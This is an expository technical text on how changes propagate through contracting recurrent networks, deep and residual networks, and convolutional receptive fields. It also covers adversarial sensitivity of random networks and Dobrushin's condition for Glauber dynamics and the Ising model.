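Checking a matrix inequality after every training step is expensive. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) describes a model that engineers can build to satisfy one automatically. It combines a linear update of the state with a layer of nonlinear units w that solve

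w_t = σ(D w_t + C x_t + E u_t + b).

The units appear on both sides of the equation, so they reach an equilibrium within each time-step. This makes the model general enough to include ordinary deep networks as special cases, but solving the equation takes time.

R2DN removes the feedback matrix D and replaces the single layer of activations with any deep network φ that has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The linear part must then have a gain below 1 from φ's output back to its input, so that a change shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

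A one-dimensional state shows how the construction guarantees this. The update is x → ax + bφ(cx) plus terms that depend on the input. Training freely adjusts c, a number β and a 2 × 2 matrix X. Let g_11, g_12 and g_22 be the entries of XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, and set

e = (g_11 + g_22 + β² + c²)/2, a = g_12/e, b = β/e.

A matrix of this form always has |g_12| < (g_11 + g_22)/2, and |βc| is at most (β² + c²)/2. Adding the two inequalities gives |a| + |bc| < 1, so the update is a contraction for any parameter values that training produces. Ordinary gradient descent therefore works without constraints. A similar construction bounds the incremental gain.

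Barbara and colleagues compared R2DN with recurrent equilibrium networks of similar size on five tasks, including modelling the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft and classifying images one pixel at a time. R2DN ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster. It was slightly less accurate on the aircraft data and on CIFAR-10, and more accurate at estimating the hidden state of a chemical reaction–diffusion system. The tested networks had guaranteed contraction but no imposed gain bound, so the results don't measure how much limiting sensitivity to inputs would reduce performance.

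A gain bound is also the same for slow and fast disturbances. Schulze and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of a recurrent equilibrium network, which makes the guarantee tighter for rapid noise. The filter applies u_t = αu_(t−1) + (1 − α)h_t twice in succession. At α = 0.9, it passes a constant error at full size but reduces an error that changes sign at every step to 0.3% of its size. On a robot arm, this design gave smoother motion and lower prediction errors than an LSTM, a standard gated network, behind the same filter.

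Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, uses the norm P to shrink a trained network. The method projects the network's state onto fewer dimensions, with a projection that never increases the size of a change as measured by P. The smaller network keeps the contraction and gain guarantees at any size, but its accuracy depends on the dimensions that remain.

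### Gates that depend on the state

Gated networks are harder to certify, because the state affects how the network responds to its inputs. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal. In the *chaos-free network*, each unit's next value is f tanh(h) + i z, where h is its current value, z depends on the input, and the gates f and i depend on both the input and the state. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that the state always stays within a bound proportional to the size of the inputs and biases, plus a term for the starting state that fades over time. But two runs with the same inputs and different starting states can have different gates, so their states might not converge.

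De Carli and colleagues prove incremental input-to-state stability if, in every layer,

ρ = f_max + ‖R_f‖/4 + ‖R_i‖z_max/4 < 1.

Here f_max and z_max are upper bounds on f and |z|, and R_f and R_i are the weights through which the state controls the gates. The factor 1/4 is the steepest slope of the function that computes a gate. All the chaos-free networks trained in the paper violated this condition, but they may still be stable because the condition is sufficient for stability, not necessary.

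Removing R_f and R_i leaves ρ = f_max, which is always below 1. On a simulated chemical reactor, this simpler network explained 95.6% of the variation by the paper's measure of fit, compared with 96.1% for the chaos-free network and 96.5% for an LSTM trained with a stability penalty. On a system of four water tanks, the fit fell from 94.0% to 92.6%. Although keeping ρ below 1 guarantees contraction, the horizon depends on the gate's weights and bias. If they allow an input of 5 to the gate function, f_max is 0.993 and the horizon is about 690 steps. An input of 10 extends it to about 100,000 steps.

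### Certifying a finished network

One can also bound a trained network's sensitivity directly by treating each time-step as a layer. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, apply a semidefinite program like LipSDP to the unrolled network. They count the starting state as an input because controllers that plan ahead often restart their model before the starting state stops mattering.

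They tested 100 networks trained to predict water levels in three connected tanks. A gradient-based search for the most damaging changes gave a lower limit on each true constant. The certified bound was less than 1% above this limit for one time-step and about 30% above it for long sequences. Testing ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower estimates, which would have made the networks look safer than they were.

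The search also showed that the networks forget early inputs. In the worst pair of sequences it found over 100 steps, the inputs were identical at first and diverged only near the end, where a difference could still affect the final output. This precision requires more computation as sequences get longer, because the matrix in the program grows with every time-step and bounding the output at each of N steps takes N separate programs.

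### Stability against long memory

Contraction makes a recurrent network robust, but it also limits what the network can learn. Gradient descent uses the derivative of the present error with respect to much earlier states, which involves a product of Jacobians, one per time-step. In a contracting network, this product shrinks at least as fast as Kρ^k over k steps, with ρ < 1, so the gradient carries almost no information about the effect of early states. Sepp Hochreiter described these *vanishing gradients* in 1991, and Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed them in 1994. Similar products appear across the layers of deep networks, where Lyapunov exponents measure their typical growth rate.

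*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) shows that a feed-forward network that sees only recent inputs can closely approximate a contracting recurrent network. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ < 1 when they receive the same input, and a change in the input changes the next state by at most L times its size. If inputs have size at most B and zero input leaves the zero state unchanged, a network started from zero always has a state of size at most LB/(1 − λ). Resetting that state to zero k steps before the present therefore changes the present state by at most λ^k LB/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.95 and LB = 1, this bound falls below 0.01 at k = 149, so a feed-forward network that sees only the last 149 inputs can compute the present state to within 0.01.

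The argument also extends to training. The gradients of the full and truncated networks differ by at most a constant times kλ^k, and with step sizes that fall as 1/t, the two networks' weights stay close. The context needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, but the multiplier can be very large because it includes a term of order (1 − λ)^(−3). If the term's unstated constant is 1, a thousand training steps require a context of about 90 time-steps at λ = 0.5 and about a million at λ = 0.95.

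In their experiments, Miller and Hardt trained networks without constraints and then retrained them with stability enforced, without retuning the other settings.

| Task and measure | Simple network | Simple, stable | LSTM | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling travel queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
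| Next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, bits (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability barely reduced the simple networks' performance, so either these tasks needed little long-term memory or the unconstrained networks had not learned to use it. The LSTMs' performance dropped considerably more on language tasks. That drop may partly come from the condition used to enforce stability, which is very restrictive. If the gate that retains memory can reach 0.99, the weights through which the state controls that gate must have a norm below 0.0001.

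### Recency in state-space models

Selective state-space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent networks built for long texts. Each token updates every number s in the state by a linear rule, s → a_t s + b_t, where a_t lies between 0 and 1 and both a_t and b_t depend on the current token. Through this recurrence, a token's influence on s is multiplied by every later a_t. If these factors average 0.95, the influence falls below 1% after about 90 tokens.

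*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compares how strongly each earlier token influences the last one in Mamba and in Pythia, a family of transformers. Tokens at the beginning and end of the text had the most influence in Pythia, while the nearest tokens had the most in Mamba. Among nearby tokens, the ratio of a token's influence in Mamba to its influence in Pythia fell roughly exponentially with distance. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) also describes this exponential decay as a recency bias.

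This pattern describes trained models on particular texts, but the linear rule does not require it. At a given token, a_t can be so close to 1 that the state barely changes. Barbara and colleagues note that built-in stability is critical to prevent such models from diverging on long sequences, so designers need to keep these factors from exceeding 1. In some other models, influence decays more slowly than exponentially.

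### Memory without decay

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to avoid vanishing gradients. In its modern form, a memory cell follows c → fc + iz, so a cell with forget gate f = 1 and input gate i = 0 keeps its value indefinitely. The usual gate function only approaches 1, but a value close to 1 can still preserve much of the cell's content. After 1,000 steps, a forget gate of 0.999 keeps 37% of the original value, while one of 0.95 keeps less than 10^(−22). A network that can hold its forget gates this close to 1 has no useful contraction rate, so the truncation argument no longer gives a short context.

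A network can also store a choice between separate states. The rule x → tanh(2x) has stable states near 0.96 and −0.96. A run that starts at 0.1 approaches the positive state, and one that starts at −0.1 approaches the negative state. The two runs stay apart forever, even though a tiny change near either state shrinks to about 17% of its size at each step. Vanishing gradients therefore don't prove that a network has forgotten, but contraction does, because it shrinks differences of every size.

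Storing a continuous quantity, such as the direction an animal is facing, requires a continuum of states. Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, shows how symmetry can provide one. If rotating the state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then rotating it, two states that differ by a rotation of 0.1 radians will still differ by exactly that rotation after any number of steps. Changes along the ring of rotated states, called a *neutral direction*, therefore neither grow nor shrink, while changes away from the ring can still contract.

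Real networks have the symmetry only approximately, and the effect of a defect depends on where it acts. A defect of size 0.01 that acts directly along the ring can erode the memory at a rate of about 0.01 per step, which erases it within a few hundred steps. If defects of the same size instead leak changes off the ring and back, and changes off the ring halve at each step, the rate is about 0.01²/0.5 = 0.0002, so the memory lasts several thousand steps. Mo's experiments confirmed that the rate grows in proportion to the size of a direct defect and to the square of the size of a leak. A defect can also make the stored angle drift steadily, which ruins the memory even if the difference between two stored angles never shrinks to zero.

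Noise accumulates along a neutral direction because nothing pulls the state back. If each step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, the stored angle is off by about 1 radian after 10,000 steps. In a linear unit that multiplies its state by 0.95 at each step, the typical error from the same noise never exceeds 0.032. Mo reduced the accumulation by training networks to arrange their states so that the expected noise disturbed the decoded angles less. This improved memory over 256 noisy steps in all twenty pairs of networks tested, with almost no loss of accuracy without noise.

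## Typical influence in deep networks

The guarantees so far hold for every direction of change, so the worst case determines them. Before training, a network's weights are random, and for wide layers we can calculate what usually happens to a small change.

### How much a layer usually amplifies a change

Let h_j be the value entering unit j of a layer with N units. Each unit applies an activation function φ, and the next layer's values are Σ_j W_ij φ(h_j) + b_i. The weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the constants b_i have variance σ_b². If each h_j changes by a small amount u_j, value i of the next layer changes by

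Σ_j W_ij φ′(h_j) u_j.

Squaring this sum produces cross terms, which average to zero because the weights are independent with mean zero. The remaining terms average (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ′(h_j)² u_j². Adding up the squared changes of all N units in the next layer cancels the 1/N. For a change in a random direction, each layer therefore multiplies the squared size, on average, by

χ = σ_w² × (the average of φ′(h)² over the layer's units).

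The slopes depend on how large the values h are. In a wide layer, each value is a sum of many small random terms, so the values follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance q. The next layer's variance is σ_w² times the average of φ(h)², plus σ_b². Poole, Lahiri and colleagues found that for tanh this variance often settles within about four layers (*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, 2016). From then on, χ is the same at every layer.

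For example, in a tanh network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.2114, a variance of q = 1 stays at 1 from layer to layer, because the average of tanh² is 0.3943 and 2 × 0.3943 + 0.2114 = 1. The average squared slope is 0.464, which gives χ = 0.929. The squared size of a change therefore falls by a factor of e every 1/|ln χ| = 13.5 layers, a distance called the *depth scale*. After 100 layers, a typical change is 2.5% of its original size. The product bound for the same layers allows growth by a factor of 10^45, because each random matrix stretches some direction by a factor of 2.8.

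### Order, chaos and trainable depth

If χ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered phase*. Any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer, until the deepest layers hold almost no information about the input. If χ is above 1, the network is in the *chaotic phase*, where even very similar inputs move apart. Their correlation settles at a value that doesn't depend on how similar they were at first, so the deepest layers lose information about the input here too. At χ = 1, the boundary between the phases, the depth scale is infinite.

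In the example, raising σ_w² to 2.15 and lowering σ_b² to 0.15 keeps q at 1 and puts the network on the boundary. With σ_w² = 2.5 and σ_b² = 0.014, χ is 1.16, and the squared size of a small change grows by a factor of e every 6.7 layers. For the ReLU, half the slopes are 0 and half are 1, so χ = σ_w²/2 and the boundary is at σ_w² = 2, the value used in He initialisation, a standard way to choose initial weights.

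Training sends derivatives backwards through the same weights and slopes, so χ also determines whether gradients vanish or explode. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) checked this on random networks with 240 layers of 300 units. The gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Training succeeded up to a depth of about six depth scales, which would be about 80 layers for the example above. In the chaotic phase, the relevant scale was the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs settles, not 1/|ln χ|. This rule fitted both sets of images and two training algorithms, but they had no explanation for the number six. Some of the runs lasted only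 a few hundred steps, so the rule partly describes how quickly training gets started.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the boundary between order and chaos. Two copies of the same input diverge when the network switches off different units for each, so their correlation can no longer settle at 1. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

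### Lyapunov exponents across depth

If we treat layers as time-steps, a deep network has a Lyapunov exponent, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which a change grows per layer. In a very wide network, the exponent equals half of ln χ, because χ is the growth factor for the change's squared size. In the example, it is −0.037.

In narrower networks, the typical change grows more slowly than χ implies, because rare cases of strong growth raise the average. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared size of the change by either 0.1 or 1.9, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but over many layers the squared size is typically multiplied by about 0.44 per layer. This factor varies much less in wide layers. For random linear layers of 300 units with χ = 1, the typical squared size after 240 layers is about 0.45 of the original.

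After training, the exponent can vary greatly from one input to another. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) calculated the largest exponent at each input for trained tanh networks. When narrow, deep networks were trained to separate two classes of points in a plane, large exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the classes, where a small shift in the input has to change the answer. The ridges faded in networks with wider layers.

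The pattern was similar for handwritten digits in a network with 16 layers of 20 units. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters, a difference that an average over all images would hide. The network made more mistakes on images with large exponents.

### Residual connections and normalisation

In a residual layer x + f(x), let J be the Jacobian of the computed branch f. A change u becomes u + Ju, with squared size

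‖u‖² + 2u·Ju + ‖Ju‖².

With random mean-zero weights, the middle term averages to zero. If the branch alone multiplies the squared size of a change by χ, the whole layer multiplies it by 1 + χ, so the change cannot vanish on average. It can still explode, depending on how χ varies with depth.

*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) calculates how influence grows with depth in fully connected residual networks without normalisation. Growth is exponential with ReLU branches because χ stays constant. With tanh branches, every layer adds to the stored values, so more units reach the flat parts of tanh. The average squared slope of tanh across units falls roughly as 1/√l at layer l, and growth slows to the exponential of the square root of depth.

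Normalising the input of each branch slows growth further. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a fixed size, which divides any change in it by the vector's original size. The stored vector's squared size grows in proportion to depth, so the contribution of the branch at layer l falls as 1/l. The total change therefore grows only as a power of depth. The table compares these patterns for branches that start with χ = 0.1.

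| Design | Factor at layer l | Squared size after 100 layers | After 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual connection, χ = 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.0006 | 10^−32 |
| Residual, ReLU | 1 + 0.1 | 14,000 | 10^41 |
| Residual, tanh | 1 + 0.1/√l | 6.3 | 470 |
| Residual, normalised | 1 + 0.1/l | 1.7 | 2.1 |

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) extends the calculation to transformers, with the simplifying assumption that attention starts out uniform. The squared size of a change grows as a power of depth, and that power is never above 1. For a standard vision transformer's initial weights it is 2/3, so the squared size grows about sixfold between block 8 and block 128. On real images, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values in the middle and deep blocks.

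Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a tanh-like function applied to each number separately, which brings back the faster growth. In Alekseev's experiments, these models trained more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed to train, while normalised models trained at roughly the same speed at every depth tested. Giving the replacement function a gentler initial slope moved the failure to greater depths, but too gentle a slope slowed training. Alekseev ran each setting only once, so small differences between settings are unreliable.

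Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks*, claims more generally that residual connections bring a network's Lyapunov exponents closer to zero, their value for a layer that passes on every change unaltered. The paper considers an infinitely deep network with independent random layers, smooth activations and a state that converges with depth. In this setting, a theorem by Furstenberg and Kifer gives each exponent as an average of ln‖Au‖ over the layer Jacobians A and the directions u that changes take in the long run.

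Borkar's proof relies on the fact that u + Au points between u and Au. That fact describes how far a layer turns a change, but the exponent measures how much the change grows in length. The claim fails, for example, when every layer multiplies changes by 0.9, which gives an exponent of −0.11. With residual connections, every layer multiplies them by 1.9, and the exponent is 0.64, which is farther from zero.

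For wide layers with random mean-zero weights, where the factor with a residual connection is 1 + χ, adding the connection brings the exponent closer to zero only when χ is below 0.618, assuming χ is the same with and without it. The connection preserves signals that would otherwise vanish quickly, but turns slow decay into growth. Weak or normalised branches are needed to keep that growth small.

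### The effective receptive field

The factor χ measures the size of a change but not its location. Location matters in a convolutional network because each unit combines a small patch of the layer below. An output's *receptive field* is the set of inputs within its structural reach, and its *effective receptive field* is the subset with non-negligible influence.

In the simplest case, the input is a row of pixels and each unit averages two adjacent units in the layer below. A path from an output unit down to the input goes left or right at every layer. With n layers, each path has weight 1/2^n and C(n, t) paths go right exactly t times, so the pixel they reach has influence C(n, t)/2^n, where C(n, t) is the binomial coefficient. With four layers, the five pixels that affect the output unit have influences 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. These are also the probabilities of getting 0, 1,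 2, 3 and 4 heads in four fair coin tosses. For large n, the influences approach a bell curve with standard deviation √n/2.

For patches k pixels wide, each layer adds an independent step that is equally likely to land on any of k positions. The variance of one step is (k² − 1)/12, and variances add, so the standard deviation after n layers is

√(n(k² − 1)/12).

For k = 3 and 100 layers, the structural reach is 100 pixels on either side and the standard deviation is 8.2 pixels. Quadrupling the number of layers quadruples the reach but only doubles the standard deviation. In two dimensions, the same calculation applies separately to rows and columns.

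The bell curve is a poor approximation at the edge of the receptive field. After 24 layers with k = 3, only one path leads to the outermost pixel, and its weight is 3^(−24), or about 4 × 10^−12. The bell curve overestimates this weight by a factor of about 400.

In linear networks with random mean-zero weights, the derivatives average to zero, but the averages of their squares follow the same recursion, so Luo and colleagues obtain a bell curve for the squared influence. Taking the square root widens the curve by a factor of √2, so the typical influence after 24 layers has a standard deviation of 5.7 pixels instead of 4. In their simulations, the width of the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

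Residual connections narrow the effective field because many paths skip layers without moving sideways. If each layer gives equal weight to its input and to a three-pixel average, the variance per layer halves. After 24 layers, the standard deviation is 2.8 pixels instead of 4, although the structural reach is unchanged.

Subsampling widens the influence. A layer with stride 2 computes only every second position, so each step in later layers covers twice as many input pixels. In a network of 15 layers with three-pixel patches and no subsampling, the receptive field is 31 pixels wide and the influence has a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels. A stride of 2 in layers 4, 8 and 12 increases these figures to 105 and 13.6. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in measurements of a trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, whose effective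 field grows from one stage to the next by roughly the stride ratio.

Training can widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network with four subsampling steps to label the parts of street scenes. Its structural receptive field was 505 pixels wide. Training increased the diameter of its effective field from about 100 pixels to almost 150, still less than a third of the structural width.

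The final width also depends on the task and the data. According to *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025), training adapts the effective field to the correlations in the data. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) found that one of the models it compared remained local after training, even though its layers connect every input to every output.

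### Adversarial directions and trained weights

The average that defines χ is taken over changes in random directions, but an adversary can choose the direction. In a wide random ReLU network with χ = 1, d inputs, a single output, He initialisation and standard Gaussian weights in the last layer, the output's gradient has length about √d. A change of size 1 along the gradient therefore moves the output by about √d, while a random change of the same size is almost perpendicular to the gradient and moves the output by only about 1.

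The output is typically about as large as the input vector, so a well-chosen change of relative size 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, can reverse its sign. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the change is about 0.3% of the input vector's size. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) attributes this weakness to such networks being close to linear. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activations. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of about this relative size reverses the output's sign.

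Even the worst case for random networks can be far below the product bound. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently wide network without biases has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of order √(d ln(eL)), where d is the input dimension and L is the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies this expression by only 2.4, whereas the product bound grows 2.8-fold with every layer. But the proof requires very wide layers, about 2.6 billion units each for 784 inputs and ten hidden layers if the theorem's unstated constant is 1.

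These calculations describe networks before training, and training can move the weights far from a typical random draw. For a trained network, one can measure the exponent at a given input, but a low value there doesn't rule out a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Storm and colleagues followed an attack that gradually changed an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at the start, rose near the decision boundary and fell again on the other side.

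Training does not guarantee a bell-shaped receptive field either. If every three-pixel filter has weights 0, 0 and 1, the network carries one pixel from the edge of the receptive field to the output at full strength. Defences against adversarial patches, which are small altered regions of an image, therefore limit the structural reach, which bounds influence for any weights.

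## Influence on probability distributions: Dobrushin's condition

In a random system, two runs can differ even when they start in the same state. Suppose that each unit on a line holds the value +1 or −1, and each step redraws one unit with probabilities that depend on its neighbours. Two runs with the same starting state but independent randomness soon disagree at many units. Comparing single runs therefore cannot reveal the influence of a change, so we measure how much the change shifts the probabilities.

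### Distances between distributions

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.7, the distance between their distributions is 0.2.

Total variation distance is also the lowest probability of disagreement that a joint construction of two random variables can achieve. A *joint construction* generates both variables from shared randomness, so that one can compare them, while each keeps its own distribution. For the two coins, draw one number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the first coin land heads if U is below 0.5 and the second if U is below 0.7. Each coin has the right probabilities, and they disagree only if U falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens 20% of the time.

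Total variation distance ignores how far apart the values are. For example, a variable that always equals 0 and one that always equals 0.001 are at distance 1, the maximum. The *Wasserstein distance* is often more useful for continuous states. It is the smallest average gap between the two variables over all ways of constructing them jointly, which is 0.001 in this example.

### The Dobrushin matrix

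The entry C_ij of the *Dobrushin matrix* is the most that a change in variable j can shift the distribution of variable i, in total variation distance, when all other variables are held fixed. The maximum is taken over all values of j and of the fixed variables. *Dobrushin's condition*, which Roland Dobrushin introduced around 1970, requires every row of this matrix to sum to at most some α below 1.

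For unbounded variables, total variation often gives useless entries. Let x_i follow a bell curve with mean 0.2x_j and standard deviation 1. The bell curves for two values of x_j can lie arbitrarily far apart, so C_ij is 1. The Wasserstein distance between them is exactly 0.2 per unit of change in x_j. If C_ij is defined as this ratio, it is a Lipschitz constant, as in the coupling matrix of a deterministic system. Dorlas and Savoie (2025), in *On the Wasserstein distance and the Dobrushin uniqueness theorem*, prove Dobrushin's theorem in this form for variables in any complete metric space. By this theorem, only one distribution on an infinite lattice fits the given conditional probabilities, so conditions infinitely far away have no effect.

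### Why two copies merge

*Glauber dynamics* repeatedly picks one of n sites at random and redraws its value from the target distribution conditioned on all the other values. Each redraw preserves the target distribution, which makes the method a standard way to sample from complicated distributions.

Run two copies, X and Y, from different starting states. Let both pick the same site i at each step and redraw it with the joint construction that makes the new values disagree as rarely as possible. The chance of disagreement is then the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions. Changing X's values into Y's one site at a time shows that this distance is at most the sum of C_ij over the sites j where the copies differ. If p_i(t) is the probability that they differ at site i after t steps, then

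p_i(t+1) ≤ (1 − 1/n) p_i(t) + (1/n) Σ_j C_ij p_j(t).

When every row sums to at most α < 1, the largest p_i shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − (1 − α)/n per step, so after t steps it is at most e^(−(1−α)t/n). The probability that the copies differ anywhere is at most n times as large. It falls below ε after

t = n ln(n/ε)/(1 − α)

steps. With 1,000 sites, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 58 updates per site. If Y starts from the target distribution, it keeps that distribution, so by then X's distribution is within 0.01 of the target too.

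### The comparison theorem

The same construction can compare two systems with different rules. Let P and Q be two distributions, and let b_j be the largest total variation distance between the conditional distributions that they give site j when all other values agree. If P satisfies Dobrushin's condition, then on any set J of sites the distance between P and Q is at most

Σ_(i in J) Σ_j D_ij b_j, with D = I + C + C² + ⋯.

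Rebeschini and van Handel (2015), in *Can Local Particle Filters Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, call this theorem a "powerful (albeit blunt) tool". In the proof for finitely many sites, X starts from P, Y starts from Q, and each follows its own rules. When both redraw site i, they disagree there with probability at most Σ_j C_ij p_j + b_i. In the long run this gives p ≤ Cp + b, and repeated substitution gives p ≤ Db, as it did for equilibria. X still has distribution P and Y still has distribution Q, so the probability that they differ somewhere in J bounds the distance between P and Q on J.

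If sites act directly only on their neighbours, influence decays exponentially with distance. As in the equilibrium bound, the entries D_ij for all sites j at distance d or more from i add up to at most α^d/(1 − α), so changing the rules at all those sites shifts the distribution at i by at most this amount. With α = 0.8, the bound is 0.058 at distance 20 and 0.006 at distance 30. For longer-range couplings, Rebeschini and van Handel weight each entry by e^(μd), as in the proof of the light cone.

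The estimate is even simpler if the rules stay the same and only the values on a fixed boundary change. The copies then disagree with probability 1 on the boundary, and each step inward multiplies the bound on that probability by α. At distance d, the influence of the whole boundary is at most α^d.

### The Ising model

In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each site holds a spin x_i of +1 or −1. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(β Σ x_i x_j), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. A larger β, which corresponds to a lower temperature, makes neighbours more likely to agree.

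If the neighbours of site i sum to S, then x_i is +1 with probability (1 + tanh(βS))/2. Flipping one neighbour from −1 to +1 raises S from s − 1 to s + 1, where s is the sum of the other neighbours. The probability shifts by

½[tanh(β(s + 1)) − tanh(β(s − 1))],

which is largest at s = 0, where it equals tanh β. With Δ neighbours per site, Dobrushin's condition therefore holds whenever Δ tanh β < 1. On the square lattice, where Δ is 4, this requires β below 0.255.

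The spins of the three other neighbours on a square lattice cannot sum to zero, so the true maximum is ½ tanh 2β, at s = ±1. This raises the limit on β to 0.275. Onsager's exact solution of 1944 puts the onset of order much higher, at β = 0.441. Below that value, the influence of a distant boundary decays exponentially. *Stability of the uniqueness regime for ferromagnetic Glauber dynamics under non-reversible perturbations* (Crawford and De Roeck, 2018) takes this known result as a starting point. Dobrushin's condition is therefore sufficient for decay but not necessary.

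On a line, correlations decay at every finite β. The rough estimate 2 tanh β < 1 fails from β = 0.55 upwards, but the exact row sum is tanh 2β, which is always below 1. The comparison theorem also gives the correct decay rate. With t = tanh β, each neighbour contributes t/(1 + t²) to the row sum, and the entries of D fall by exactly a factor of t per site, which matches the true correlation t^d between two spins at distance d. At β = 1, this factor is 0.76, although the row sum is 0.96.

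Dobrushin's condition is closer to the true limit for the class of all graphs with a given maximum degree than for a single lattice. *Simple Parallel Algorithms for Single-Site Dynamics* (Liu and Yin, 2021) cites proofs that Glauber dynamics mixes quickly on every graph of maximum degree Δ if (Δ − 1) tanh β < 1. When (Δ − 1) tanh β exceeds 1, it mixes slowly on some graphs. The rough form of Dobrushin's condition is the same inequality with Δ in place of Δ − 1.

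| Condition | Largest β with four neighbours |
|---|---|
| 4 tanh β < 1 | 0.255 |
| 2 tanh 2β < 1 (exact rows, square lattice) | 0.275 |
| 3 tanh β < 1 (any graph of maximum degree 4) | 0.347 |
| Onset of order on the square lattice | 0.441 |

Even a more careful proof could not raise the limit of 1 on the row sums for every system. Dorlas and Savoie cite a result by Barry Simon that some interactions arbitrarily close to Dobrushin's region allow more than one distribution.

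### What fails at a phase transition

Above β = 0.441, the square lattice has two phases, one with mostly positive spins and one with mostly negative spins. If every spin on the edge of a huge square is fixed at +1, Yang's 1952 formula gives an average spin at the centre of about 0.91 at β = 0.5, however large the square is. Fixing the edge at −1 makes the average −0.91. The boundary therefore determines the centre's likely sign at any distance, even though each spin interacts only with its four neighbours, so no bound of the form α^d can hold.

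At the transition itself, the influence still fades with distance, but more slowly than exponentially. The correlation between distant spins falls as the distance to the power −1/4, so it halves only when the distance grows sixteenfold.

An external field that favours one sign removes the second phase. Crawford and De Roeck prove that the gap between the central spin's average under all-plus and all-minus boundaries then decays exponentially with the size of the box. Their result holds for every β and every nonzero field, including many cases where Dobrushin's condition fails.

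Crawford and De Roeck analyse the dynamics with a different joint construction, in which all copies update the same site together using the same random number. Because neighbours tend to agree, a copy that starts with a plus spin wherever another copy has one will continue to do so. Every other copy therefore stays between the copies that started all plus and all minus, and once these two agree at a site, the starting state no longer matters there. They also show that the influence of the starting state still fades quickly after any sufficiently small change to the rules, such as slightly different temperatures on alternating sites. Their result covers all cases with a single phase except the critical point.

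### Sharper matrix conditions

Row sums are a crude summary of the matrix. If a hub has 100 neighbours and every link has influence 0.05 in each direction, the entries in the hub's row add up to 5, but the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.5. Later work showed that a largest eigenvalue of at most 1 − ε is enough for Glauber dynamics to mix in about n ln(n)/ε steps.

Leake and Oveis Gharan (2026), in *Trickle-down Theorems via C-Lorentzian Polynomials II*, also replace the entries of the Dobrushin matrix. The new entry for a pair of sites is the strongest correlation between any function of one site's value and any function of the other's when all other sites are fixed. The largest eigenvalue of the new matrix never exceeds that of the Dobrushin matrix. If the new matrix's largest eigenvalue is at most 1 − ε, the dynamics mixes in a number of steps that grows at most roughly as n^(1+1/ε). For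 ε = 0.1 this is n^11, a much weaker guarantee than the classical one.

Leake and Oveis Gharan find no gain for random graph colourings but a large one for a model of telephone networks. In this model, each site holds a whole number from 0 to K, the numbers at any two neighbouring sites sum to at most K, and each configuration has probability proportional to λ raised to the sum of all the numbers. With ten neighbours per site, the classical argument requires λ below about 0.1 for any K, while the new argument allows about 0.4 when K = 9.

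### Simulating many sites at once

Glauber dynamics updates one site at a time, so simulating it directly makes poor use of a parallel computer. In the continuous-time version, each site has its own random clock that rings once per unit of time on average, so n sites make about nT updates by time T. But updating two neighbours at the same moment, each from the other's old value, simulates a different process. Updating neighbours one after another avoids this error but can slow the simulation by a factor as large as the number of neighbours.

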